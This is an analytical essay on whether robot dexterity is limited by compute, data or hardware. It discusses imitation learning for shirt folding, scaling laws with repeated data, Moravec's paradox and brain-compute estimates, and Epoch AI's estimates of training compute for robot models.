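# Robot learning at scale: does dexterous skill need more compute or more data?

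## What would it mean for robot skill to be short of compute or short of data?

Manipulation means moving and changing objects with a robot's hand or gripper. Factory robots have done it for decades by repeating programmed motions on parts that always arrive in the same place. Dexterous skill is a harder kind of manipulation that depends on precise contact, coordinated fingers or hands, or handling soft and shifting objects such as cloth. Engineers have had little success programming it by hand, so researchers record many examples of a task and use them to train a policy, a model that turns what the robot senses into its next movements.

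Models similar to those that control robots now write software and prove theorems, but robots still struggle to handle laundry. Language models improved as developers trained them on more text with more computation. A robot policy could be short of either. It is compute-limited if more computation on the existing data would improve it a lot, and data-limited if only more or better data would. The robot's hands and sensors could also be the limit, in which case further training will not help. Which of these limits applies matters for forecasts that measure progress towards full automation in computing power.

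### From a folded shirt to a policy

Staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, taught a pair of robot arms to fold T-shirts. *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) documents the project from the first recording to the finished robot. The staff recorded demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. Each operator moved two small "leader" arms, and the robot's arms copied them joint by joint. One camera filmed from between the arms and one from each wrist, and encoders in the motors measured the joint angles. The robot had no touch, force or depth sensors.

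The system stored the three images, the state of the arms and the operator's command 30 times a second. Each command consisted of 16 numbers, one for each of the seven joints and the gripper on each side. After several weeks at eight stations, the team had 5,688 recordings, totaling about 131 hours or 14.1 million frames.

Each frame then serves as a training example. The policy receives the images, the joint angles and the instruction "fold the t-shirt", and outputs the next 30 actions, a total of 480 numbers covering one second of motion. The prediction error is the difference between these actions and the ones the operator took in the recording during that second. Training adjusts the policy's parameters a little at a time to reduce this error. This is imitation learning, which many papers call behavioural cloning. A short sequence of actions like this is called an action chunk. Lazzati,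 Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, note that nearly every large robot-training effort of recent years trains policies to predict chunks rather than single actions.

A sleeve has several good places to grasp, and a policy that outputs their average may grasp nothing. Hugging Face's policy avoids this with flow matching, a method taken from the model in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). During training, software blends random noise into the recorded chunk of actions, and the network predicts the direction from the noisy version back to the recorded one. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true directions. On the robot, the network starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions until it reaches a usable chunk, which takes ten small steps in π0's case.

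A policy can have low error on held-out demonstrations and still fail at the task. Its actions determine what its cameras see next, so a slightly misplaced grasp produces a view that no demonstration contains, the next action is a little worse, and the errors compound. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared four kinds of policy on picking up a ball, scoring them on 25 demonstrations kept out of training and in 930 trials on a real arm. Within each kind, more demonstrations brought lower error and more success. Across kinds, however, the ranking by error was the reverse of the ranking by success. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, usually because the arm never left its rest pose. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal that failure, since the demonstrator always moved. Part of the reversal is an artefact, because Cowling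 scored that policy over shorter stretches of motion than the others. Success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task, therefore needs to be measured separately.

Hugging Face's first policies, trained on all 131 hours, succeeded in 20 to 40 percent of trials and never folded a shirt that started crumpled. The team then assembled 1,200 recordings that used a consistent technique, some of them new, and trained further on those. The best policy succeeded in 90 percent of 20 trials, including all ten from a flat shirt and eight of ten from a crumpled one. Hugging Face concludes that data, not the model, had been the bottleneck. Better data does seem to have been necessary, but it helped little without the right training method. Training a checkpoint with 35 percent success on the curated recordings alone raised its success rate only to 40 percent. The rate rose to 75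 percent when the team also gave more weight to the moments that advanced the fold and expressed each action relative to the arm's current position.

### What a vision-language-action model adds

Hugging Face trained its policy starting from π0 and its successor π0.5, two vision-language-action models (VLAs) from the company Physical Intelligence. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a model from 2023, and write such a policy as π(A | o), the probability of an action chunk A given an observation o, which consists of camera images, a language instruction and the robot's joint state. Any policy that follows instructions fits that description. A VLA differs from the others because most of its network, called the backbone, comes from a model pre-trained on images and text, mostly from the web. In π0 the backbone has 3 billion parameters, and Black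 and colleagues attached an "action expert" of 300 million, which uses the backbone's processing of the scene to produce the movements.

Training on robot data then has two stages. In pre-training, Black and colleagues used more than 10,000 hours of recordings from seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks, plus public datasets. Post-training fits the model to one task, using about 5 hours of data for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. They wanted both stages because clean demonstrations rarely contain mistakes, so a policy trained only on them has no examples of recovery. The broader, uneven data contain plenty of recoveries but do not show fluent work.

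The backbone complicates any comparison of compute with data because its pre-training used a good deal of both from outside robotics. Black and colleagues argue that a large model is practical only with the backbone, because one trained from scratch on robot data would overfit. As evidence, they compare their model with a 470-million-parameter model that has no backbone. The smaller model followed instructions much less accurately, but they acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of its size from that of its lack of pre-training.

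### Where the data come from

Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate that about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of good, accessible text exist, and points out that there is no comparable public stock of robot data. Developers of recent leading models report roughly 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data, by Kadam and Parsa's count, and people had to produce nearly all of it deliberately.

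Robot training data comes from five main sources. Teleoperation yields recordings that match the robot's real abilities, but every hour of data requires a robot and a person. Handheld-gripper data, also called UMI data after the Universal Manipulation Interface, comes from people doing the task with instrumented grippers and no robot. Video of people is far more plentiful, but it contains no robot actions, so developers have to infer them. Simulation can supply as many demonstrations as the available compute allows, provided the simulator gets the physics right. Finally, a robot can practise on its own, and developers can train on its attempts according to how well each one went.

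For shirts, Hugging Face rejected two of these methods. It ruled out simulation because simulators do not faithfully reproduce how fabric crumples and slides, and trial and error from scratch because it would have taken too many attempts on a real robot. The team did combine practice with teleoperation. An operator watched the policy run, took over when it failed, demonstrated a recovery and handed control back, which added data where the policy was weak.

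### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as data, model size or computation grows. The standard one comes from language models:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b term by term in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. L is the model's error on material it has not seen. E is the error that remains at any scale because some of the material is unpredictable. For example, an operator who folds the same shirt twice will not move identically. N is the number of parameters in the model, and A/N^a is the error added by the model's limited size. D is the amount of training data, measured in tokens for text, and B/D^b is the error added by limited data. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, a and b from many small training runs, then use the formula to predict the error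 of a large one.

Training computation follows from the same two quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The factor is 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust that parameter.

As an illustration, suppose a and b are both 0.3, the model-size term is 0.02 and the data term is 0.20, so the excess error (the part above E) is 0.22. Since 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2, a tenfold increase in either N or D halves its term. Ten times the parameters would reduce the excess error to about 0.21, while ten times the data would reduce it to about 0.12. Even an infinitely large model would leave it at 0.20, so this policy is data-limited. If the values of the two terms were swapped, the policy would gain far more from a larger model.

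In the example, ten times the parameters raises C tenfold, and so does ten times the data, because the model has to process all of the new examples. A developer who is short of data may therefore well want more compute too, once there is more data to train on. If data were unlimited, the best use of ten times the compute in this example would be to train a model about a fifteenth of the present size on about 147 times the data, giving an excess error of roughly 0.09. Small exponents also make a data shortage slow to fix, since reducing the data term from 0.20 to 0.02 would take more than 2,000 times as much data.

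It is not obvious what D should count when the formula is applied to robots. Hugging Face's data can be measured as 14.1 million frames, 5,688 recordings, 131 hours or somewhat over 25 different T-shirts, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Kadam and Parsa complain that a large share of papers describe their training data in incompatible units or do not quantify it at all.

### Overfitting and repeated data

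The standard formula also assumes that the model trains on each example only once. Robot developers seldom have enough data for that. The batch size and number of steps that Hugging Face reports imply that its final training stage went through the curated recordings at least eight times. Repetition uses more compute without requiring new data, but it risks overfitting, in which a model fits the particulars of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Cowling's policies trained on 12 demonstrations reproduced those 12 almost perfectly and had the lowest success rates on the robot.

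Lovelace and colleagues measured how much repeating data hurts by training hundreds of language models, with up to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes over the data. They added a penalty term to the formula. In its simplest version, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a constant that depends on the training method, R is the number of extra passes, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. Repeated data still help through the ordinary data term, but the penalty grows with every pass, and faster for large models on small datasets. Past a certain compute budget, more passes do harm, and the compute is better used to train a larger model.

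One of their comparisons shows what a data limit looks like. With 250 million unique tokens and ordinary settings, doubling the computation from 5 × 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP very slightly worsened perplexity, a measure of error on text, from 22.9 to 23.1. With strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero during training, the same doubling improved perplexity from 21.7 to 20.3. Strong weight decay also cut the penalty constant by about 70 percent. The data were the same in both cases, so whether a model is data-limited depends partly on how its developers train it.

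*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) presents a formula that counts unique examples separately from total examples seen, and splits the error into terms for too small a model, too little training and overfitting. Under this formula, for any finite dataset, increasing the model beyond a certain size worsens the best achievable result, however much compute is available. The paper then holds the total budget fixed and raises the price of data a thousandfold, from that of web text to that of expert labels. With illustrative constants, the best plan then uses about 140 times less data, a model about 20 times smaller, and about 1,250 passes over the data instead of about three.

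Bryant and Liu disagree with Lovelace and colleagues partly because the two groups study different questions. Lovelace and colleagues fix the data and let computation grow. The groups also measure error differently. Bryant and Liu count the lowest error reached during training, so extra passes over the data can never raise the error in their formula, whereas Lovelace and colleagues count the error at the end. Robot developers are probably closer to Bryant and Liu's case, because each of their examples is expensive. But both formulas describe prediction error, and there is some evidence that repetition affects robots differently.

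In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained π0.5 to move a chess king between two named squares and tested each version in 1,000 simulated trials. With 100 demonstrations, the loss on held-out data was lowest after about 2,000 training updates and had more than doubled by the end of training, which would usually indicate severe overfitting. Yet the success rate rose from zero to 10 percent over the same period. Cowling's explanation for a similar result is that the loss in flow-matching policies measures how well the network repairs corrupted demonstrations at every noise level, and this can get worse while the actions it finally outputs get better. A rising loss is therefore weak evidence that a robot policy has had enough training.

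Kripner and Straka's results also show both kinds of shortage in a single experiment. Below about 4,000 updates, no version succeeded, whatever data it was trained on. At 9,000 updates, success was 10 percent with 1,000 demonstrations and 11 percent with 10,000, so ten times the data made almost no difference. Smaller datasets did as well as larger ones until training had gone through them once, and then fell behind. With the full 10,000 demonstrations, success was still rising at the highest update counts, from 60 percent at 165,000 updates to 64 percent at 237,000. The experiment covered only one task, with one training run per setting, but the pattern fits the formulas, which imply that a policy can be compute-limited early in training and data-limited later.

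### Three explanations and what each predicts

If robots lack dexterous skill because they lack compute, larger models and longer training should improve performance on a fixed dataset. But a larger VLA usually has a backbone with more web pre-training, so an improvement may not come from size. A larger model is also slower, and it could fail despite better predictions if it falls behind the moving cloth. Hugging Face's policy already takes 100 to 200 milliseconds to produce one second of motion.

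If robot skill is short of data, more or better recordings should help at a fixed model size, while a larger model trained on the old recordings should add little. Whether extra data helps also depends heavily on how long the model trains. In the chess experiment, extra demonstrations were useless at 9,000 updates but valuable after much longer training. Scaling studies of robots are therefore hard to interpret unless they report how long each model trained and how many passes it made over the data.

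Researchers can test whether hardware is the obstacle without a training run, by having a skilled human steer the same robot. If the hands and sensors are the problem, the human should fail too. If the human succeeds, the mechanics are good enough for that task. Kripner and Straka's operator, for example, succeeded in 259 of 261 recorded moves with a cheap and flexible arm. Success is weaker evidence that the sensors are good enough, because an operator standing next to the robot sees more than its cameras do. Failure can also be misleading, because an awkward steering device may be the cause.

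Hardware can also limit skill by making the training data worse. Potter points out that teleoperators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, so their recordings may be poor examples of delicate work. A policy trained on them would look data-limited in a scaling study, but more recordings of the same kind might not help it much.

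## Why might physical skill need more computation than reasoning?

The idea that physical skill takes unusual amounts of computation predates robot learning. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

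According to Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991), programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems by 1965. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

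Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. People are not very good at it, so it seems hard, while perception and movement seem easy because everyone does them well.

### Programming, running and learning

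People who cite Moravec's paradox often merge three claims: that physical skill is hard to program, that it takes more computation to run, and that it takes more computation to learn. Moravec's evidence was only about the first two. Engineers wrote the robot programs of the 1970s by hand, so there was no training to measure.

The difficulty of programming matters much less now that policies learn from demonstrations, and forecasters have gone wrong by relying on it. *What AI can currently do is not the story*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of Frey and Osborne, who in 2013 expected automation to depend on programmers planning explicitly for every contingency. Later developments overturned that expectation.

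In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec estimated how much computation running a skill takes, starting with the retina. The retina checks about a million points for edges and motion roughly ten times a second, and an efficient vision program needs over 100 calculations for each check, so matching the retina takes about a billion calculations a second. In 1991, he scaled this up to the whole brain and got ten trillion a second. By that measure, the average computer of the time was a million times less capable than a person at perception and movement, but about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess.

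That gap has closed. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, which is higher than Moravec's figure but similar to a single Nvidia H100 chip. Moravec expected a billion operations a second to be enough for a first general-purpose robot that could find objects and control its arms. An H100 performs at least 100,000 times that many, yet robots still struggle with laundry. Processing speed at run time can still limit a particular policy, but it no longer explains why robots' physical skills lag in general.

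John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, responded to an early version of Moravec's argument in 1976. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, he wrote that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power.

The remaining claim, that physical skill takes more computation to learn, is the one that matters for training budgets. Moravec's observations do not establish it, though the robotics company Generalist AI had this claim in mind when it remarked in *GEN-0* (2025) that its results echo Moravec's paradox.

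### What neuron counts can show

One argument for the learning claim is based on how much of the brain serves movement. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, a smaller structure under the back of the brain that is best known for coordinating movement. Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, estimate that it has over 50 billion neurons. These figures are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the total of 86 billion comes from four male brains, and that another laboratory found an average of about 67 billion in five female brains.

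Not all of those cerebellar neurons are for movement. Fiez and Stoodley explain that the older parts of the cerebellum serve balance, eye movements and motor control, while the newer outer parts connect to networks for language and thought. People born without a cerebellum tend to walk late and speak unclearly, but they also tend to have delayed language and do poorly in school.

Comparisons between species give somewhat better evidence that dexterity demands a lot from the brain. Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues (2016), in *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality*, watched 36 primate species handle food in zoos and ranked their actions, from simple one-handed movements to using both hands on different objects. Species with larger brains for their body size handled food in more complex ways. Humans, observed in a Zurich university cafeteria, scored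 5.40, above the 4.98 predicted from their brain size.

Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, found a similar pattern in the bones of 95 living and extinct primates, where relatively long thumbs, which help with precise grips, went with larger brains. The link was with the neocortex, and they found none with the cerebellum. This weakens the case for using the cerebellum's neuron count to estimate how much computation dexterity needs. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, offer some evidence that the cerebellum does matter. An elephant has 251 billion neurons in its cerebellum, 97.5 percent of its total, and they suggest that this may reflect specialised sensing and movement.

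Even an exact count of the neurons used for manipulation would not be enough to calculate how much compute training needs. In the formula C ≈ 6ND, the number of neurons or their connections corresponds at best to N, the size of the model, and D, the number of examples the learner needs, would still be unknown. Fiez and Stoodley suggest that the cerebellum may help people learn from a small number of trials by predicting the result of each movement and correcting itself when the prediction is wrong. If they are right, the brain may use a very large N partly to keep D small.

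### The brain's training budget

Erdil estimates the brain's training computation directly. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and each firing is roughly equivalent to one arithmetic operation in an artificial network. That gives the 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second mentioned above. A person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, so the total is 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP.

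This figure covers everything a person learns by 30, including language, reasoning and handling objects, yet Erdil notes that leading AI systems already train on as much computation or more. At the same rates, the first year of life, about 30 million seconds, would come to between 3 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI puts π0's training at 6 × 10^22 FLOP, counting its backbone, so a robot model has already used about as much computation as the one-year-old in Moravec's comparison.

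Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms than AI systems for some tasks. Those should be the tasks that are evolutionarily old and important for survival and reproduction, because natural selection is slow and improves only abilities that affect them. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is old too, but being good at it gave little advantage while other members of the species were bad at it.

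If robots have to learn with worse algorithms, they will need more of something else to reach the same skill. That could be computation, but Erdil gives at least as much weight to data. Language is a recent skill in evolutionary terms, and models can train on far more text than a person could read. Handling objects is a much older skill, and robots have no comparable supply of training data for it. So his argument gives a reason to expect physical skill to take a lot of resources to learn, but it doesn't show that those resources are mainly compute.

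In December 2024, Erdil also used the argument to forecast that AI would automate mathematics, the reasoning parts of research, and software engineering before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. So far the order looks right, since AI systems now prove theorems and write software. But there is also a great deal of public code to train on and very little robot data, so a forecast based only on data could have produced much the same order.

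### Inherited knowledge

Moravec's own explanation can be read as an argument about data. In *Mind Children* he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience about the world. In 1991 he added that robots would need instinctive knowledge, like people's sense of how hard to throw a stone, and would have to know in advance things like how much force turns a tap. A robot could in principle get that knowledge from recordings, but if the recordings lack it, more computation on them would not supply it.

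In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson noted that many AI researchers thought their fields were limited by how much their programs knew. If they were right, there was no particular reason for progress to follow computer power. Moravec replied that unconscious skill needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes", meaning both fast computation and a large store of knowledge. He still thought computing power determined the pace of progress in 1998, but accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received an enormous amount of it. Robot developers today may be close to that situation, since the computers that train the largest language models already exist.

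The best objection to the inherited-knowledge reading is that the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which is less than a gigabyte of information. Storing the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 100 terabytes at one byte each. Erdil therefore argues that evolution can only have passed down a design for the network, a way of training it and some basic instincts, rather than a trained network.

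I find this convincing against the idea that people inherit skills in detail.

This argument is weaker against the idea that evolution provided useful head starts, which can take up very little space in the genome. For example, newborns close their hands on whatever touches their palms, which gives them practice at grasping straight away. If evolution mainly provided a better way of learning instead, AI researchers could search for one themselves. The search would take a lot of computation, but it would be spread over many experiments, so it would not appear in any single robot model's training budget.

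### Small brains that handle objects well

Some animals handle objects skilfully with very small brains. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) says a bee has about a million neurons. He also describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. After several failed attempts, it wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, pulls, and eats the lobster. Even among mammals, greater dexterity does not always go with a larger brain. Heldstab and colleagues cite a study of carnivores that found no correlation between brain size and forelimb dexterity.

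One reply is that insects are skilful only within a fixed routine. In *Mind Children*, as excerpted on biblio-excerptise, Moravec describes a wasp that drops a paralysed caterpillar outside its burrow, opens the entrance and then drags the caterpillar in. If an experimenter moves the caterpillar a short distance while the wasp is at the entrance, the wasp fetches it and repeats the motions of opening the burrow, apparently for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the caterpillar. The wasp's behaviour is closer to a factory robot's than to that of a person folding an unfamiliar shirt.

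Another reply is that the wasp did not have to learn much. An insect's nervous system is small enough for its genes to specify much of the wiring, so the learning took place over many generations. Insects are therefore good evidence against the claim that physical skill needs a lot of computation to perform. They are weak evidence about how much computation it takes to learn, since a skill that needs little to perform can still have needed a great deal to acquire.

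The octopus example is harder to dismiss, because sealed fishbowls are not part of an octopus's natural environment. But the evidence is a film scene, not a controlled experiment. An octopus also has soft, sucker-covered arms, which may make the task easier for it than for a robot with a two-fingered gripper.

### Has anyone tested the paradox?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, on the site AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox. He says a proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers instead look at the tasks that interest them and ignore the many that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox appears to hold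 whether or not it is true in general.

This is a good objection to using the paradox as a general rule. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that manipulation takes a lot of computation to learn. That claim could be true even if, across all tasks, difficulty for humans were unrelated to difficulty for machines.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for AI. He thinks the difficulty depends on whether a domain is closed, with fixed rules and quick, accurate feedback, as in chess. AI systems have since gone further in mathematics than his essay would suggest. But a computer can check a formal proof, so this success fits his explanation, based on feedback, and Moravec's, based on evolution, equally well. A robot gets feedback slowly, one physical attempt at a time.

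Narayanan's most useful example is computer vision, which people once cited as proof of the paradox. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012, although researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s. He attributes the delay to a lack of graphics processors, which supports the compute explanation. However, the breakthrough also depended on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, so this example does not separate the effect of compute from that of data either.

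### What researchers would have to measure

Comparing physical skill with reasoning requires a common scale, because the percentage of shirts folded can't be compared directly with the percentage of theorems proved. One option is the amount of training computation a model needs to match a person with a given amount of practice, such as 100 hours. Researchers would have to measure this with enough data that adding more no longer helped, because otherwise a shortage of demonstrations could look like a need for more computation.

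For robots, that means training models of several sizes on the same large dataset until the success rate stops rising, and counting the backbone's computation as well as the robot training. Testing the inherited-knowledge explanation requires a separate comparison. If robots mainly lack the knowledge that animals inherit, a policy trained on many recordings of physical interaction should beat one trained without them using the same total computation.

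## How much computation do robot models use?

Robot models are trained with far less computation than the leading AI systems in other fields. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the largest manipulation models typically used about 1 percent as much, and concluded that a lack of compute did not seem to be limiting progress in robotics. The estimate is rough but probably in the right range. The conclusion is harder to judge, because developers may use little compute for several reasons, only some of which imply that more would not help.

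### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch's trend lines for training compute put leading AI models of all kinds about 100 times above leading robot manipulation models as of August 6, 2025. To find robot models, Epoch searched two public lists of robot-learning research and its own database of AI models, and took suggestions from two robotics experts. It kept the manipulation models that their developers had tested on real robots, and estimated the training compute of 26 of them, released between 2018 and June 2025. It classed 14 as "leading" because each was among the five largest so far when it came out. Epoch then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these 14 models' compute over time, and another to that of the leading AI models of all kinds since 2018.

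The table gives some of Epoch's estimates, with xAI's language model Grok 4 for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training FLOP | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation | OpenAI | August 2018 | 2.2 × 10^20 | 2.3 million |
| PaLM-SayCan | Google | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 200 |
| RT-2 | Google DeepMind | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 880 |
| OpenVLA | Stanford and others | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4,500 |
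| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 | 8,200 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | NVIDIA | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 860 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1 |

Most individual robot models were far more than 100 times behind. The trend line for robot models had reached 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP by August 2025, but every 2025 robot model in the dataset used less. The one that used the most compute, a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video model fine-tuned to control a robot, used 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

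PaLM-SayCan and Inner Monologue, both from the summer of 2022, still hold the record for training compute among robot models, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. In both, a large language model called PaLM picked the robot's next step, and the total matches Epoch's estimate for training PaLM alone. Epoch calls PaLM-SayCan a major outlier. Refitting Epoch's robot trend line to the other 12 leading models lowers it to about 10^24 FLOP and widens the gap to a little over 200 times. But the 90 percent confidence band around Epoch's own trend line extends up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, where the gap would be only about 20 times. It seems safest to read "100 times" as somewhere between tens and hundreds.

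### What the figures include

Epoch counts all the training that went into any parameters that affect the robot's actions. For RT-2, that includes the training of its backbone, the 55-billion-parameter model PaLI-X. It also includes the training of the two models Google used to build PaLI-X, an image model with 22 billion parameters and a language model with 32 billion.

Epoch includes this earlier training because it can improve a robot's perception and planning. The robot-specific training tends to use much less compute. Epoch examined it for ten of the 26 models, and GR00T-N1.5 used the most, about 10^23 FLOP, on data that included synthetic and simulated recordings. That is about a sixth of GR00T-N1.5's total compute. Grok 4 used about 5,000 times as much compute as GR00T-N1.5's robot-specific training.

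For dexterous skill, the robot-specific figure seems the better guide, even though it rests on only ten models, because the total can jump without any change in how well a robot uses its hands. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that the robotics company Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models, which help them work out what to do. If Epoch counted those models the way it counted PaLM, the gap between Figure's robots and the frontier would nearly vanish, even though the policy that moves their fingers would be the same.

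Epoch leaves out the compute developers use to generate training data or run simulations. It does the same for language models, so the comparison is consistent, but the omitted compute can be large for robots. NVIDIA used its Cosmos models to produce training data for GR00T-N1, the predecessor of GR00T-N1.5. The largest Cosmos model took an estimated 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 20 times GR00T-N1's total of 1.4 × 10^23.

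The rule also excludes experiments and failed runs, since they contribute nothing to the final parameters. *LAP* (2026) reports that training its 3-billion-parameter robot model took about 50 hours on 64 Google chips. All the pre-training experiments, including models trained for comparison, took about 200 large runs and more than 4,000 hours on the same hardware, or about 80 times as long. That total leaves out early prototypes, debugging and later fine-tuning. A team can therefore be short of compute for research even when its final training run needs little.

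### Robot models since the comparison

Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its work, listed no update to the robot comparison as of late November 2026. Individual models from 2026 suggest that the backbones of robot models now take much more compute to train, while robot-specific training still uses little.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a robot model that the electronics company Xiaomi released in July 2026. It comes in three sizes, from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters, and its backbone is Qwen3-VL, which builds on the Qwen3 language models. *UberWeb* (2026) calculates the training compute of those language models with the formula C ≈ 6ND. The 8-billion-parameter version trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. By Epoch's rule, the largest Xiaomi model therefore has more training compute than any 2025 robot model in Epoch's dataset, and about 28 times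 as much as π0.5, before it trains on any robot recordings. This growth came from developers training small language models on far more text, which robot developers did not have to do themselves.

At least one 2026 robot model is much larger, with 50 billion parameters, and may inherit more computation. Koetsier (2026) reported on it in October in *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*.

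The robot-specific part is harder to estimate, but *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate it for NEO-VLA, a model from November 2026. The model's backbone has 2 billion parameters, and its robot data total 9,927 hours from nine public collections. More than a third of those hours are simulated.

The calculation starts with the number of tokens in one training example. NEO-VLA receives images from up to three cameras at two moments, and divides each image into at most 88 tokens:

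88 × 3 × 2 = 528 image tokens

The instruction, the joint readings and a few other inputs bring the total to roughly 600.

Training on robot data then had two phases. In the first, Fan and colleagues kept the backbone frozen, so it processed the examples but did not change. The factor in the compute formula is then 2 instead of 6, which is also what *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses for this kind of step. The phase lasted 113,400 updates with 8,192 examples in each, or about 929 million examples:

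2 × (2 × 10^9) × 600 × (9.29 × 10^8) ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP

In the second phase they trained the whole model for 150,000 updates, or about 1.23 billion examples. The usual factor of 6 now applies:

6 × (2 × 10^9) × 600 × (1.23 × 10^9) ≈ 8.8 × 10^21 FLOP

The sum is about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The part of the network that produces the actions adds little because it is small and processes few tokens. The true figure may be somewhat lower because many recordings have fewer than three camera views. The estimate for the *LAP* model is similar. Google rates the chip used for *LAP* at 918 trillion operations a second, so 64 of them could perform at most about 1.1 × 10^22 operations in 50 hours. In practice, chips reach perhaps a third to a half of their rated speed.

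The robot-specific training of NEO-VLA, a late-2026 model, took about a tenth of the compute that GR00T-N1.5 used in mid-2025. Grok 4 used about 45,000 times as much compute as that NEO-VLA training. But NEO-VLA is not among the largest robot models. Training a 10.5-billion-parameter model in the same way on 100,000 hours of recordings would take about 50 times as much compute as NEO-VLA, or around 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The biggest robot-specific runs of 2026 have probably passed Epoch's 2025 peak of 10^23 FLOP, but even a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP would use only about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

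Robot-specific training is also getting harder to separate from general training. *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents a general NVIDIA model that handles text, images, video, sound and robot actions together. NVIDIA then trained it further on robot recordings to make a policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, trained a video model from scratch for robot control, mostly on web video that contains no robot actions. Counting the training on web video as robot-specific would give a much larger figure for robot-specific compute than counting only the training on robot recordings.

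### Does low use mean low need?

Epoch notes that many of the strongest manipulation systems come from companies that also train far larger models of other kinds. These companies could train their robot models with much more compute but choose not to. Epoch infers from this that extra compute would help little under current conditions, perhaps because data are scarce and hardware is limited. If those constraints ease, developers could quickly use the spare compute. Epoch calls this a compute overhang and expects that it could speed up progress.

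Epoch estimates that Meta's language model Llama 4 Behemoth, from April 2025, took 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Two months later Meta released V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot model for which Epoch estimates 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth as much. Because Meta trained both models, lack of access to compute can't explain the difference.

Robot models may use little compute because companies are unwilling to give them more. A company has to divide its chips between robots and products that already sell, such as coding assistants. It could reasonably give robots a small share even if a larger one would improve them. Epoch rules this out because the same companies build both kinds of model, but that only shows that they have the compute, not that they would use it on robots if it helped.

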